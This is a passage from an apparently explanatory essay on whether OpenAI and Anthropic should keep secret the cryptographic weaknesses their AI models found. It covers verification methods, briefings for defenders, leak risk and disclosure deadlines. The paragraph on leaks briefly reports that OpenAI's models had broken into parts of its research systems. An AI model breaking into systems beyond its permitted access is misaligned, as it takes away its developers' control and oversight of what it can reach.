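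OpenAI and Anthropic also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument supports continuing to test models, but it weakens the case for secrecy. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, withholding them protects the public only briefly, while defenders don't know which systems to fix first. A hospital that can convert ten systems this year would benefit greatly from knowing which ten use an affected algorithm.

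The disagreement therefore depends largely on how soon somebody else will find the weaknesses. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, which suggests that a third could too, and the companies acknowledge in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. But both used unreleased models that few others can match. Withholding seems right for the first months, when a warning alone can start the easiest migrations, but it becomes harder to justify as other developers catch up.

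Cryptographic research adds to shared knowledge of which algorithms withstand attack only if it is published, and Anthropic publishes some of its own. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES. Neither affected any system in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the fact that AI gained such abilities while the world is still choosing its new algorithms. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that in the best case, algorithms that survive AI attacks will deserve more confidence.

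Outsiders also can't check a secret result, though they have reason to want to. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to impress investors while reassuring governments, and a dramatic discovery could help them win over investors. The American and British confirmations make it very unlikely that the discovery is invented or worthless, but outsiders still can't judge how serious it is.

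Some checks are possible without publishing the method. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A company could also keep the code secret and forge a signature on a message an outsider chose, though this would reveal which algorithm is affected. Such a demonstration wouldn't work for an attack that is still too slow to run. Reducing the work from 2^128 steps to 2^110 would make an attack 262,144 times faster but still impractical, so experts would have to study the mathematics. The company could show the mathematics in confidence to independent cryptographers and let them publish a judgement of the attack's severity.

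Anthropic used another method in Project Glasswing. For many unpatched flaws, it published a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full description, and promised to release the description after the fix. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. This doesn't prove that the description is correct, but it would let the public compare what a company knew with what it was telling people at the time. The December statement doesn't include a hash.

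Early access and private briefings also leave some defenders waiting for information that others already have. Cloudflare's Matthew Prince wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" but could not give all the details. Briefing Cloudflare makes sense because it carries traffic for many websites, and its customers may get the protection without doing anything. Organisations that run their own servers don't get this help. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor warns that critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough. Developers could reduce this problem by choosing participants, including volunteer-run projects, according to how many people depend on their software, and by publishing how others can apply.

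Every additional person who knows the details makes a leak more likely, and a leak can abruptly end the head start. This happened to PHP's developers when the identifiers of two flaws got out a day before the fixes. In cryptography, other researchers would know where to look from the name of an algorithm alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. These precautions matter because OpenAI's models had broken into parts of its research systems only five months earlier.

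Secrecy also leaves room for rumours. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks guessed that a rumour about a broken algorithm had prompted the NSA's warning. The companies' statement two days after the article confirmed that there were real discoveries behind it. A framework's owner who waited for the rumour to be confirmed or denied would have lost little time, but one who rewrote the framework around it would have been guessing which algorithm was affected.

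The companies have given no date for publishing the details. They could commit now to a date, or to a condition such as a stated share of internet traffic using post-quantum methods, and let an outside body approve any extension. Framework owners would then know when to expect the evidence, and organisations that have put off migrating would have a deadline they could not extend themselves.
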